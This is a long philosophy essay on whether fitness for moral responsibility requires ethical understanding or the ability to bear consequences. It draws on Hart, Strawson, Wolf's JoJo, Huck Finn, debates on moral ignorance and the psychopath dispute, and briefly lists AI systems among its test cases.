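# What readiness for moral responsibility requires: ethical understanding or the ability to bear consequences

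## What it means to be fit for moral responsibility

People are morally responsible if others can properly praise or blame them for what they do. Ordinary adults are, and most people think that very young children are not yet. Suppose a boy of five throws a stone through a neighbour's window. He can say that it was naughty, but his parents apologise and pay the glazier. At some point in the next fifteen years he will be ready to answer for such an act himself, and there are two natural accounts of what will have changed by then. One is that he will understand right and wrong, rather than just know what gets him shouted at. The other is that he will be able to bear the consequences, which include facing the neighbour, paying for the glass and living with having done it. Both changes usually happen over the same years, so there is usually no need to decide which one made him ready.

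The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes having the powers that make someone a responsible agent from being responsible for a particular use of those powers. Here, being "ready" or "fit" for responsibility means having those powers. An adult who has them may still be blameless for breaking a window if the stone flew up from under a lawnmower. A toddler may clearly have caused the same damage without being fit for responsibility.

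### Hart's sea captain

The word "responsible" has several senses, which the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated in the 1960s with an invented story that Johnson reprints in *Responsibility*. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone else aboard. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court and a civil court each found against him, and Hart adds that since the captain is still alive, he is morally responsible for many deaths.

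Hart found four senses of responsibility in the story. Role-responsibility is the set of duties that comes with a post or task, such as the captain's duty to keep people safe. Causal responsibility is simply having caused something, so a storm can have it as well as a captain. The courts were deciding the captain's liability-responsibility, which is whether he met the conditions for punishment or for paying damages. Hart adds a moral counterpart, which is whether someone meets the conditions for blame. The doctors vouched for the captain's capacity-responsibility, which Hart took to consist of three abilities: to understand what law or morality requires, to deliberate and reach a decision about it, and to keep to that decision (quoted in Gardner 2008, *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*). Because these abilities are facts about a person's psychology, Hart thought it made sense to describe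 someone's responsibility as "diminished" as well as absent.

The captain also behaved irresponsibly, which involves a different sense of responsibility. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, argues that Hart was wrong to treat this sense as a branch of role-responsibility. She suggests that a responsible person, in the complimentary sense, might be better understood as someone who has perfected the capacities the doctors were looking for. She also points out that someone with no responsibilities cannot be irresponsible. The captain could not have behaved irresponsibly if he had been unfit for responsibility. So the readiness the boy will one day have is not the same as good conduct, or even reliability, since many fully responsible adults have neither.

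Capacity and liability point towards the two accounts of what the boy lacks, because understanding comes first on Hart's list of capacities and liability is exposure to consequences. Gardner draws the contrast more sharply, between basic and consequential responsibility. Basic responsibility is the ability to explain oneself as a rational being by offering a justification or an excuse, even a poor one. A person has consequential responsibility when they must bear the adverse results of a wrong through changes in their rights and duties, such as a duty to apologise or make repairs, or exposure to punishment. Because a rule can impose a liability but cannot give anyone an ability, Gardner concludes that a law treating babies as basically responsible would create only a legal fiction.

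Gardner's pair is close to the two accounts but does not quite match them. A person might give intelligible reasons for everything he does and still have very little grasp of moral reasons. A person can also be liable for consequences he is unable to bear. For example, a court can order a bankrupt captain to repay the value of a ship. Liability does not require fault, either. Johnson gives the example of a company that must pay for the harm a defective product causes, even though it did everything possible to make the product safe.

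Blame requires more than liability of that kind. On Johnson's account, a person is typically blameworthy when she could understand and control her behaviour, did something she was not supposed to do, and thereby caused harm. These conditions do not include an ability to bear the consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* mentions remorse, blame and having to make amends, but as consequences a person may face once she is judged responsible. Understanding is therefore a recognised condition of responsibility, while the ability to bear consequences tends to be treated as part of what follows from it. Anyone who wants to make that ability a condition of fitness for responsibility needs to argue for it.

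### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

Hart approached responsibility through the law, while P. F. Strawson, another Oxford philosopher, approached it through ordinary dealings between people. The immediate purpose of Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) was to settle a dispute about determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix everything anyone does. In one of its examples, someone who treads on another person's hand by accident, while trying to help, may cause just as much pain as someone who does it out of contempt, but the contemptuous act will provoke a resentment that the accident will not. On Strawson's view, people care a great deal about whether an action shows good will, ill will or indifference.

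Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes. Bystanders and offenders can have related feelings: a bystander can feel indignation on the victim's behalf, and the offender can feel guilt or remorse. Strawson thought all these attitudes rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of regard. To hold someone responsible is to make that demand of them and to be prone to these feelings when they flout it.

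Two kinds of plea can turn resentment aside. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" suggest that, despite appearances, this injury did not come from a lack of regard, and others still expect regard from the agent in future. Someone who says "He's only a child" invites the injured party to stop demanding that regard, or to stop demanding it in full. The American philosopher Gary Watson later introduced the terms now in general use for these pleas. An excuse clears a fit agent of blame for one act, while an exemption removes the agent from the group of people it makes sense to blame.

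People tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude towards someone exempt from moral responsibility. They see him as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". They may pity him, fear him, or even love him in some ways. They can fight or negotiate with him, but they cannot really quarrel with him, because quarrelling assumes that the other person might see the point.

Strawson's examples of exemption are sweeping, and he admitted that his contrasts were crude. Gardner draws finer distinctions, arguing that mental illness normally removes responsibility only for actions that spring from a delusion or a compulsion. Once a child has begun to ask "why?" and to expect the question in return, he argues, it remains open how much of her behaviour she can answer for. Strawson's view of children was close to this. He described parents as moving gradually from handling a child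 towards treating her as someone who can be at fault, with no point at which the change occurs. It therefore seems safer to think of fitness as a matter of degree, and perhaps as something a person can have for some actions but not others.

Strawson's lecture contains both accounts of what the boy lacks and closely connects them. He counted anyone wholly lacking in moral sense as exempt, and by moral sense he meant being open to guilt, remorse and the feeling of obligation, rather than knowing rules. He also thought that offenders who have such feelings are inclined to accept punishment as their due, without the resentment they would normally feel towards someone who hurt them. On this view, feeling guilty is both a way of seeing that one did wrong and a way of suffering for it. If Strawson was right, understanding and bearing consequences may be harder to separate than the broken window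 suggests. But he was describing human beings, and he traced these attitudes to human nature and to life in human communities, so it does not follow that the two must go together in every possible agent.

### One broken promise, three kinds of responsibility

Suppose a man has promised to drive his elderly neighbour to a hospital appointment. That morning he decides to stay in and watch the football instead, and he does not ring her. She takes a taxi too late and misses the appointment.

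The neighbour can see from the act that he is careless of other people, or at least of her, and she may think less of him for it. This is attributability, which means that the act expresses his character or values. She can also ask him why he stayed at home when he could have come, or at least telephoned, and he can reply. This is answerability, which requires the ability to weigh one course of action against another. Finally, she can be angry with him, expect an apology, ask for the taxi fare and refuse to lend him her ladder. This is accountability, which means that others may fairly blame him, penalise him or make demands of him because of what he did.

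Watson separated attributability from accountability in 1996. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011), by Fischer and Tognazzini, restates his contrast as one between being responsible and holding responsible. Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that answerability is a third kind of responsibility, and in a later book he matched each kind with its own feelings. Talbert's 2016 review of that book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, describes a scheme in which admiration and disdain respond to character, pride and regret to judgement, and gratitude and anger to the regard that one person shows another. Other philosophers have given "answerability" different meanings.

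Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility is useful when a person is fit for one kind but not another. He holds that a psychopath can deserve disdain for his cruelty and still not be accountable for it. He also thinks that some adults with mild intellectual disabilities are poor candidates for criticism of their moral judgement, yet quite able to feel what they have done to someone when that person confronts them.

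Some philosophers reject the division of responsibility into three. Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker, defends a unified account, and T. M. Scanlon likewise holds that attributability is all there is to responsibility. Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, rejects that view, arguing that we should be able to say someone is bad without saying he is to blame for it. Phineas Gage was a sober railway worker until an explosion drove an iron bar through his skull, after which he became dissolute and antisocial. Levy thinks it plausible that Gage was then disagreeable without being blameworthy. The dispute need not be settled here, because even Scanlon, as Levy reports him, grants that imposing a sanction raises the further question of whether it is fair to put that burden on that person.

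The two conditions matter most for that question of fairness. Attributability requires little of either, if Shoemaker is right that a person can merit disdain for cruelty while hardly seeing the force of moral considerations. Answerability requires some grasp of reasons but does not seem to require any ability to bear consequences. Accountability involves both moral demands and consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson argued that a moral demand makes sense only if its recipient can understand it. One might add, more disputably, that consequences make sense only if there is someone who can bear them.

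### The two conditions and four cases

Under the understanding condition, an agent is fit for moral responsibility only if it understands enough about right and wrong to see why an act of its own would be wrong. Under the consequences condition, an agent is fit only if it can bear the consequences of what it does, whether by being open to sanctions, suffering from them, living with the deed or making good the harm. How much understanding is enough and which of these four ways of bearing consequences matter are both large questions.

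The conditions also apply at different times. An agent needs understanding when it acts, but the consequences come later, sometimes after the agent is gone. If Hart's captain had gone down with his ship, no court could have punished him and he could have repaired nothing, yet people would presumably have gone on blaming him. Talbert makes a similar point about anger at the dead, who could once have recognised the wrong they did but no longer can. So a plausible consequences condition has to concern what an agent is able to bear while it exists, rather than require that every wrongdoer actually bear the consequences.

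Four cases put pressure on the conditions from different sides:

- A young child, like the boy with the stone, has a partial grasp of right and wrong and feels a scolding keenly, while his parents pay for the damage.
- A psychopath is an adult who can recite the moral rules and serve a prison sentence, but who has serious difficulty in seeing other people's interests as reasons.
- A company has no feelings of its own, yet it has assets that a court can take, and Pettit, in *Responsibility incorporated*, argues that it can carry full responsibility for a disaster even where no individual member does.
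- A present-day AI system can discuss moral problems fluently and carry out long tasks by itself, but it ordinarily owns nothing, and whether it can suffer is an open question.

Fitness for moral responsibility also requires control. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces to Aristotle the idea that responsibility rests on the capacities to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and to direct one's own behaviour. A person having a seizure may understand morality perfectly and be able to pay for whatever he knocks over, but he isn't responsible for the damage because he can't control his movements. To keep differences in control from affecting the comparison, we assume that control is present in all four cases, so nobody jogged the boy's arm and no outsider has taken over the AI system. But some theories tie control to understanding. Levy holds that people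 control only what they know they are doing. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory of control is the most influential of its kind, hold that an agent has the relevant control only if the process behind the action is responsive to reasons, including some moral ones. On a theory like theirs, assuming that an agent has control already assumes that it has a little of the understanding in question.

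## What ethical understanding is, and how much of it could be required

The understanding condition could ask for very little or a great deal. The boy of five who called his stone-throwing naughty already understood something about it. A judge with thirty years of hard cases behind her understands far more. The possibilities form a ladder, with the least demanding at the bottom:

1. Knowing that a rule forbids the act. The boy knows that throwing stones at windows is one of the things he gets shouted at for.
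2. Having the concept of a moral wrong, as distinct from a broken convention. He sees that eating with his fingers would be fine if his parents allowed it, but that smashing the neighbour's window would be wrong whatever they allowed.
3. Grasping why the act is wrong. He sees that the window belongs to someone else, who will have to pay for it and could have been standing behind it.
4. Caring about that reason. The thought of the neighbour counts with him when he has the stone in his hand, even if nobody would ever find out.
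5. Ethical sophistication. He can deal with hard cases and competing principles, such as whether to break a car window to free an overheating dog when the owner may be back any minute.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, puts toddlers below the second rung. They can act, but they have no moral concepts, and having such concepts plausibly requires at least the ability to tell moral norms from conventional ones. The paper is mainly about whether something without consciousness could be a moral agent, but it is also relevant to the step from the second rung to the third. Someone could look up each situation in a moral rulebook, give every consideration the weight printed there and act accordingly. Such a person might behave very well but would not understand why a promise matters more than a football match.

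### Understanding why a broken promise was wrong

The philosopher Alison Hills gave a more exact description of the third rung in 2009. Let p be a moral claim and q the reason why it is true. In the case of the man who promised to drive his neighbour to hospital and watched the football instead, p is that he was wrong to stay at home, and q is that she was relying on his promise. Hills's account also needs a similar case, with its own claim p′ and reason q′. Suppose a woman was wrong to go away for the weekend without feeding her friend's cat (p′), because the friend had left it in her care (q′). On Hills's account, the man understands why he was wrong only if he can do six things:

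1. Follow someone else's explanation of p. His daughter tells him that the neighbour had arranged no other lift because she trusted him, and he can see how that makes it wrong.
2. Explain p in his own words. "She was counting on me" would do.
3. Draw the conclusion p from q. If he hears only that a man let down someone who was relying on his promise, for the sake of a football match, he can conclude that the man was probably wrong.
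4. Draw the conclusion p′ from q′. When he hears how the friend left the cat, he can work out that the woman was wrong to go away without feeding it.
5. Supply the right explanation, q, when he knows only that p. He points to the neighbour's reliance on him, rather than to how cross she was.
6. Supply the right explanation, q′, when he knows only that p′. He can say what was wrong with leaving the cat.

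Hills holds that each ability is necessary, and suspects that the six together are sufficient. She thinks someone can know why an act is wrong without these abilities, because one person can pass knowledge on to another. In her example, Mary has thought hard about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If Mary is right, Eleanor now knows why it is wrong. But Eleanor has no answer if someone asks her about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions.

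Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, agrees that Eleanor is worse off than Mary, but thinks this is because she knows less. On Sliwa's account, how much a person knows depends on which possibilities she can tell apart and rule out. Mary can distinguish crowded stalls, unsuitable feed, the separation of mothers from their young and terror on the way to slaughter, and she knows which of them occur. Eleanor knows only that something like this happens. Several weeks of conversation with Mary might give her the knowledge she lacks. Sliwa therefore takes understanding why something is wrong to be just knowing enough about why it is wrong. What counts as enough varies with the setting, much as a drawer may be empty by a kitchen's standards but not by a vacuum chamber's.

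Sliwa's other disagreement with Hills matters more for responsibility. She describes Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing in every situation because she notices what matters in it. When pressed to explain her choices, Julie shrugs and says that it's just the right thing to do. Sliwa thinks that Julie still has deep moral understanding. She also cites George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma, where he saw the condemned man step around a puddle and realised for the first time what was wrong with cutting a life short. Orwell did not reason his way to this. So Sliwa defines the capacity for moral understanding as the ability to acquire moral knowledge, whether by perception, feeling, imagination or argument. Belkoniene (2024), in *Moral understanding*, also treats moral grasp as a kind of knowledge, but grounds it in a moral appreciation that he links to virtue and feeling.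 Whether understanding requires feeling is a separate question, which matters most for agents that may have none.

Neither Hills nor Sliwa was proposing a requirement for moral responsibility. But if the six abilities were required, Julie would lack moral responsibility, and it would make no sense to blame her if for once she left a neighbour waiting. That conclusion seems wrong. She would explain her reasons poorly if the neighbour asked, so the six abilities may matter more for answerability than for accountability. Sliwa's broader capacity seems the better measure for accountability.

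Fitness also has to depend on having the capacity rather than on using it. Brink (2013), in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy*, explains why by comparing three degrees of responsiveness to reasons. A strongly responsive agent recognises and acts on every sufficient reason, and so never does wrong. If fitness required this, every wrong act would prove that the wrongdoer was unfit, and nobody could ever be to blame. A weakly responsive agent needs to respond in only one possible situation. This standard is too low, because an agoraphobic man who could leave his house only under threat of death would meet it, and it would be harsh to blame him for not going out to stop a minor theft. Brink settles on moderate responsiveness, which means regularly recognising reasons and acting on them, and he admits that "regularly" is deliberately vague.

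This affects how to read the fourth rung. The man with the football match did not care enough about his neighbour that morning, and that is what she blames him for. If responsibility required people to care about the reasons against what they do, selfishness would be a complete defence. At most, it can require that they are able to care. The dispute over psychopaths is mainly about whether it requires even that.

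### JoJo and Huckleberry Finn

The best-known argument that responsibility requires a sound grasp of morality comes from Wolf's (1987) *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, which imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up at his father's side, admires him and comes to share his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and on reflection he wants to be this sort of person. Wolf was replying to philosophers who held that people are responsible for whatever comes from their deepest selves. JoJo's cruelty clearly does, yet she found it doubtful that he was responsible for it. She argued that he lacks sanity in a special sense, the ability to know right from wrong.

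JoJo's childhood matters to the argument only because it left him unable to recognise certain wrongs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers who agree with Wolf argue that it is unfair to expose a person to the harm of being blamed for wrongs he cannot recognise, because nobody can reasonably expect him to avoid them. Wolf drew the same conclusion, in part, about Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists who could not help having the mistaken values their societies had given them. Those cases make her view harder to accept. They also show that this inability can be confined to one area, since a slaveholder might understand well why he should keep a promise to another slaveholder.

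Wolf expected her readers to share her judgement about JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, found that their students needed a good deal of coaching before they would, so they ran a survey. Each student read one of three versions of the story, with 30 students to a version, and rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. When the story left out his childhood, the average rating was 5.8. When it said that his father had brought him up in isolation, the average was 4.77. In the third version, JoJo had the same childhood but then spent a year in a country whose leaders respected their people. The average there was 4.93, not significantly different from the second. JoJo's upbringing seems to have reduced the students' blame without removing it.

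These were small groups of students at one American university, and a survey cannot show whether blaming JoJo would be fair. But Faraci and Shoemaker also make an objection that does not depend on the survey results. Wolf concludes that JoJo is unable to know that torture is wrong, but her story establishes only that he does not know it. If he could have come to see what was wrong with torture, however slowly, he was a competent agent with terrible beliefs. If he could not, Wolf's argument from fairness has force, but most of the students were perhaps not imagining anyone that damaged.

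Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn has false moral beliefs too, but behaves well. Travelling down the river with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, Huck becomes convinced he is helping to steal a poor woman's property. He writes a letter to tell her where Jim is, and feels washed clean of sin. Then he remembers Jim standing watch in his place so he could go on sleeping, and how glad Jim was when Huck came back out of the fog. He tears up the letter, accepting that he will go to hell for it.

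Nomy Arpaly, who wrote about such cases with Timothy Schroeder in 1999, thinks that Huck deserves praise. On her reading, he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being and acts on that, although the opinions he professes give him no way of saying so. He responds to the reasons that make the act right while believing it is wrong. Huck may merely be fond of Jim, and may have been willing to hand over a stranger, but the memories that stop him are of kindness, trust and gratitude, which are moral reasons even if he would not have called them that.

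If Arpaly is right, not everybody climbs the ladder in order. Huck is on the fourth rung, since he cares about the right thing, but he could not give Hills's explanation of why helping Jim is right, because he doesn't believe it is. His case also shows that a person's stated moral opinions can be a poor guide to what he can respond to.

Faraci and Shoemaker (2014), in *Huck vs. JoJo*, tested whether other people see it this way. Respondents read about Tom, a racist who comes across a black man who has fallen in the street. When Tom spat on the man, they gave him 6.68 out of 7 for blame if his family had taught him to respect everyone, and 5.4 if he had learned his racism as a child on an isolated island. When Tom helped the man up, against his own principles, the island upbringing raised his score for praise from 4.28 to 5.40. If the bad upbringing had simply made Tom seem less responsible,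 it would have lowered both scores. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people blame the Tom from the island less for failing to do the right thing, and praise him more for doing it, because it is harder for him.

### Whether moral ignorance is an excuse

Wolf would exempt JoJo, at least for his cruelty. Gideon Rosen has argued for a different conclusion, that many people who are perfectly fit for responsibility have an excuse for what they did because they did not know it was wrong. In notes for a paper, Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, called the distinction between a wrong act and a blameworthy agent the crucial one in this area. He doesn't deny that slavery was a dreadful wrong. He doubts that every slaveholder was to blame for it. The argument has four premises:

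1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for the ignorance.
2. This is true of ignorance about morality as well as ignorance about facts.
3. He is to blame for his ignorance only if he has mismanaged his beliefs, for instance by ignoring objections that he ought to have considered.
4. Many people who do wrong in good conscience have not mismanaged their beliefs.

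It follows that those people are not to blame. The first premise is easy to accept for factual ignorance. In an example from *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011), Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, believing it is sugar, and she may be blameless for poisoning him. *Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen 2003) defends extending the principle from cases like Anne's to moral ignorance. An ancient slaveholder who had never met anyone who objected to slavery would be a plausible example of the fourth premise.

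Only real ignorance would count as an excuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes a plausible argument that someone who believes an act is wrong has no excuse for doing it, even if his belief falls short of knowledge.

Huck applies Rosen's argument to himself. He pleads that he was "brung up wicked" and so is not much to blame for helping Jim. Then he remembers that he could have gone to Sunday school, and decides that his ignorance is his own fault. But the Sunday school would have taught him that people who help slaves escape go to everlasting fire. Managing one's beliefs responsibly may not help much when all the respectable sources of advice are wrong.

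Rosen's reasoning can lead to a much wider scepticism. A person may mismanage his beliefs without realising that this is wrong. The first premise then applies again, and he is to blame for the mismanagement only if he is to blame for that further ignorance. For him to be to blame at all, the chain has to end with him knowingly doing wrong. Other people would find it hard to tell whether he ever did, so they could seldom be confident in blaming anyone. William FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, answers that a person can be to blame for ignorance that comes from arrogance, laziness or a lack of curiosity, if he could reasonably have been expected to do better. His reply keeps the first premise but implies that culpable ignorance is much more common.

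Harman responds more directly by rejecting the second premise. She thinks many people are blameworthy for acts they sincerely believed to be permissible, even though they managed their moral beliefs as well as anyone could ask. Mason (2015), in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*, also doubts that every blameworthy, morally ignorant person made a mistake in forming their beliefs. The two sides are usually called the Parity Thesis, which holds that moral and factual ignorance are alike in principle, and the Asymmetry Thesis, which denies this (Hartford 2019, *Moral and Factual Ignorance*).

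*What's Special about Moral Ignorance?* (Wieland 2017) challenges two arguments for Harman's side. One is that moral ignorance always shows a lack of good will. Anne wishes Bill no harm, whereas a man who knows exactly what slavery does to people and sees nothing wrong with it does not care about them as he should. This argument fits the slaveholder well but not Huck, who is as mistaken about slavery as his neighbours but has good will towards Jim. The important question seems to be whether a particular act came from indifference, and a false moral belief is strong but not conclusive evidence that it did.

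The other consideration is that moral truth is always accessible. Facts can be hidden from a person, as the contents of the sugar bowl were hidden from Anne, but the slaveholder had everything he needed to see the moral truth. This is harder to believe of someone with JoJo's upbringing. It is also in tension with the opening of a later paper, *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?* (Harman, 2019), which describes how smart, thoughtful people who are trying to live morally still go wrong. Perhaps a truth can be accessible and still very hard to reach, but then the difficulty should presumably affect how much someone is blamed, as it did with the people who read about Tom.

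Neither Rosen's conclusion nor Harman's settles how much understanding fitness requires. If Rosen is right, the slaveholder has an excuse, even if he could have seen that slavery was wrong had someone argued the point with him. If Harman is right, people can be to blame for an act without having reached even the first rung in relation to it, but blame might still require that they were able to reach a higher one. Wolf's claim is about that ability, so a reader could agree with her about JoJo and still side with Harman against Rosen.

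*Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits* defends a view of this kind, on which ordinary blame applies to anyone who grasps enough of morality to belong to the moral community. Most people grasp enough, JoJo doesn't, and Huck is a borderline case. The view doesn't specify exactly how much is enough. A reasonable estimate, on the evidence so far, is the ability to reach the third rung for the kind of act in question, by Julie's route if not by Hills's. Just knowing the rules seems too little, because a person who saw morality as a list of prohibitions could recognise that he had disobeyed but not that he had wronged anyone.

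### Why sophistication is too much to ask

Almost nobody puts the threshold at the fifth rung. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor have described moral agents as having an integrated and "richly embodied" understanding of moral life, and Semler replies that it is unclear whether most human beings have this understanding. People often act on intuition and find their own moral judgements confusing, and even philosophers struggle to hold a coherent view. Yet theories of responsibility start from ordinary adults as the standard examples of responsible agents, so a condition that exempted most of them would be a reason to reject the theory.

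A person also doesn't need sophistication to see what is wrong with most of what people blame one another for. The man who stayed in to watch the football didn't have to weigh competing principles. Ethical theory might have helped him describe what he did, or rationalise it, but to see that it was wrong he needed only to think of the woman waiting for her lift. If sophistication were required, he could also avoid responsibility by never thinking seriously about morality.

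There is a better case for a higher bar when decisions are hard and the person making them has power over others. Sliwa gives the example of choosing whether the only dose of an untested Ebola drug should go to an American who caught the disease while volunteering or to a local doctor. She thinks people can answer such questions only by careful reflection, if at all. Suppose the choice falls to a health minister whose grasp of morality is only good enough for cases about promises and broken windows. If it is unfair to blame JoJo for missing what he could not see, it may be unfair to blame the minister for giving the drug to the wrong person. Sliwa's point about settings also supports a higher bar. She might properly say at a dinner party that she understands why smoking causes lung cancer, but would hesitate to say so at a convention of lung specialists. Likewise, a grasp of morality that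 counts as understanding between neighbours may not count as understanding in a ministry.

But if the higher bar were a condition of blame, the less a minister understood, the less anyone could blame him for, and the people he harmed would have nobody to answer to them. It is more sensible to treat sophistication as a qualification for the job. Mistakes in a powerful post can do serious harm, so those choosing someone for it have good reason to demand more of candidates than of ordinary adults. Someone who accepts the post takes on what Hart called role-responsibility, including a duty to prepare for its decisions or seek help with them. An unsophisticated person can understand that duty, because he can see that it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives on a question he has not thought through.

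People who rely on advice still need some ethical understanding of their own. Sliwa considers Sara, who is bad at judging moral questions by herself but defers to reliable advisers and generally acts well. Unless she chooses them by luck, Sara has to recognise honesty, kindness and good sense, and that takes some moral competence. A minister with only that much competence could still be to blame for surrounding himself with flatterers, even if he could not judge the question about the drug himself.

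## Whether a responsible agent must understand morality: the dispute over psychopaths

JoJo's case is a poor test of whether responsibility requires moral understanding, because his story doesn't settle whether he was unable to see that torture was wrong or just failed to see it. Many philosophers have turned instead to psychopaths, whom they usually picture as people who can reason about everything except morality. If such a person can be responsible, then responsibility doesn't require moral understanding, but if he can't be, his lack of moral understanding seems to be the only thing that could explain why.

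The modern picture of the psychopath comes from Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. His patients were expert manipulators whose offences ranged from cheque fraud and bigamy to assault, though most were not murderers. Ramirez, in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, quotes Cleckley's description of a patient called Frank, who was sharply intelligent but seemed colour-blind to goodness, evil, love and horror. Frank could repeat the words and say glibly that he understood them, but he had no way of realising that he did not understand them.

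The psychologist Robert Hare developed the Psychopathy Checklist, now the standard measure, from Cleckley's work. An assessor interviews the person, reads their file and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items, which include superficial charm, lack of remorse, shallow emotion, impulsiveness and juvenile delinquency. Ramirez reports that ordinary people score 5 or 6 out of 40 and prisoners 12 to 18 on average. The threshold for a diagnosis is between 25 and 30, depending on the country.

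Philosophers tend to discuss a purer case. Talbert (2021) explains in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* that he and his opponents both stipulate a generally rational agent who cannot see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. A hypothetical example is Victor, who befriends a widow, borrows her savings by falsely claiming he needs an operation, and buys a sports car. He planned this for weeks, and would have dropped the idea if he had thought the police would catch him. When she finds out and weeps, the noise irritates him.

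It is not obvious what to think about Victor. In *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, Baxter admits that he has trouble finding any intuition about psychopaths and says others seem to have the same trouble. He criticises R. Jay Wallace, a leading writer on responsibility, for listing psychopaths among the accepted exemptions before looking for an explanation. The case for exempting Victor has to rest on arguments rather than intuition, and there are two main ones.

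### The argument from fairness

Wallace begins with the people who do the judging. To hold Victor responsible is to be prone to resentment or indignation in dealing with him. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Feeling Good*, a review of Wallace's book, he proposes to find the conditions of responsibility by asking when it would be fair to take up this stance. His answer is that it is fair only towards people who have the power to grasp moral reasons and to control their behaviour accordingly. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, defend a similar view. The argument runs roughly like this:

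1. To hold someone accountable for a wrong is to expose him to sanctions, if only to reproach.
2. It is unfair to expose anyone to sanctions for a wrong that he had no fair opportunity to avoid.
3. A person has a fair opportunity to avoid a wrong only if he is able to recognise that it is wrong and to act accordingly.
4. So it is unfair to hold someone accountable if he lacks those two abilities, which together make up moral competence.

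In support of the second premise, Brink and Nelkin point out that people excuse coercion as well as insanity. A cashier who opens the safe with a gun at her head may understand morality perfectly, but the threat leaves her no fair chance to refuse. A person with a severe mental illness may lack a fair chance to avoid doing wrong even when nobody is threatening him, because of what he is unable to see or do. If people are excused because they lacked a fair chance, the same principle explains both excuses.

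The exemption could extend to many breaches of convention. In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2014) describes the view that a psychopath would not be fully to blame even for jumping a queue. Queues are only a convention, but people plan around them, and pushing in is wrong partly because it upsets those plans. Someone who cannot understand why that matters would be fully to blame only for breaking conventions when doing so inconveniences nobody, as perhaps with the rules of fashion.

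The first premise does not hold for every kind of blame. If the widow resented Victor without telling anyone, he would lose nothing by it, so it is hard to see how she would be treating him unfairly. The argument works better for open reproach and punishment, because he does lose something by them.

The third premise is also open to question. Victor knew that fraud was illegal and that people go to prison for it, so in one sense he had every opportunity to avoid it. Brink compares a person without empathy to a colour-blind driver, who can't see that a traffic light is red but can see that the top lamp is lit, and so has no excuse for driving on. A person could learn from others that fraud is wrong without feeling anything for the victims. Brink thinks a fair opportunity requires the ability to recognise wrongdoing, and perhaps to tell greater wrongs from lesser ones, but not a very subtle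 understanding of what makes them wrong.

That sets the requirement lower than the third rung, which is grasping why an act is wrong. It may be high enough for penalties, since a man who knew the rule and the penalty for breaking it can hardly complain that the court punished him without warning. But reproaching Victor means accusing him of ignoring the widow's claim on him, which he was never able to take into account. The fairness argument therefore gives a better reason to require moral understanding for blame than for fines or imprisonment.

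### The argument from communication

The widow would like her savings back, but a cheque from Victor's insurers would not put an end to her resentment. She wants him to see what he did to her. Gary Watson, Stephen Darwall and David Shoemaker have all built arguments on this feature of blame. Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, sets out their common structure:

1. A morally responsible agent must be a suitable person to blame.
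2. Blame is resentment or indignation, and these are messages addressed to the wrongdoer.
3. A person is a suitable addressee only if he has the capacities needed to respond to the message.
4. The response that blame seeks is guilt, which the wrongdoer expresses by apologising and making amends.
5. Only a morally competent agent can respond in that way.

So a morally responsible agent must be morally competent. To explain what she means by an addressee, Macnamara describes telling her children to clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms herself, the children have not done as they were told. Similarly, nobody else can be sorry on Victor's behalf. Guilt matters here as an acknowledgement of the wrong, whether or not the wrongdoer deserves to suffer it.

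T. M. Scanlon objects that people often keep their blame to themselves, and that a private state of mind is not a communication. Macnamara replies that a "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while still in the garage. She thinks resentment has the function of producing guilt, much as hearts have the function of pumping blood. On her account, past resentment often led wrongdoers to feel guilty and repair the damage, which helped hold moral communities together, and people raised in those communities came to care about morality enough to feel resentment themselves. She admits that psychologists have studied reactions to frightened and angry faces far more than reactions to resentful ones, so her claim about guilt rests partly on everyday experience.

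Talbert raised a harder objection in 2008. Prisoners in Nazi concentration camps surely blamed their murderers, and their blame still had a point even though it failed to move the guards. Watson replied that a Nazi does occasionally return to the moral point of view, because he has cared about some people or values all along, whereas a psychopath has no such point of view to return to. Macnamara thinks this reply leaves it unclear why the difference matters. She argues that blaming someone who is incapable of responding is like promising a donkey a carrot. The promise is faulty because a donkey cannot be a party to a promise, and it would still be faulty if the donkey got its carrot.

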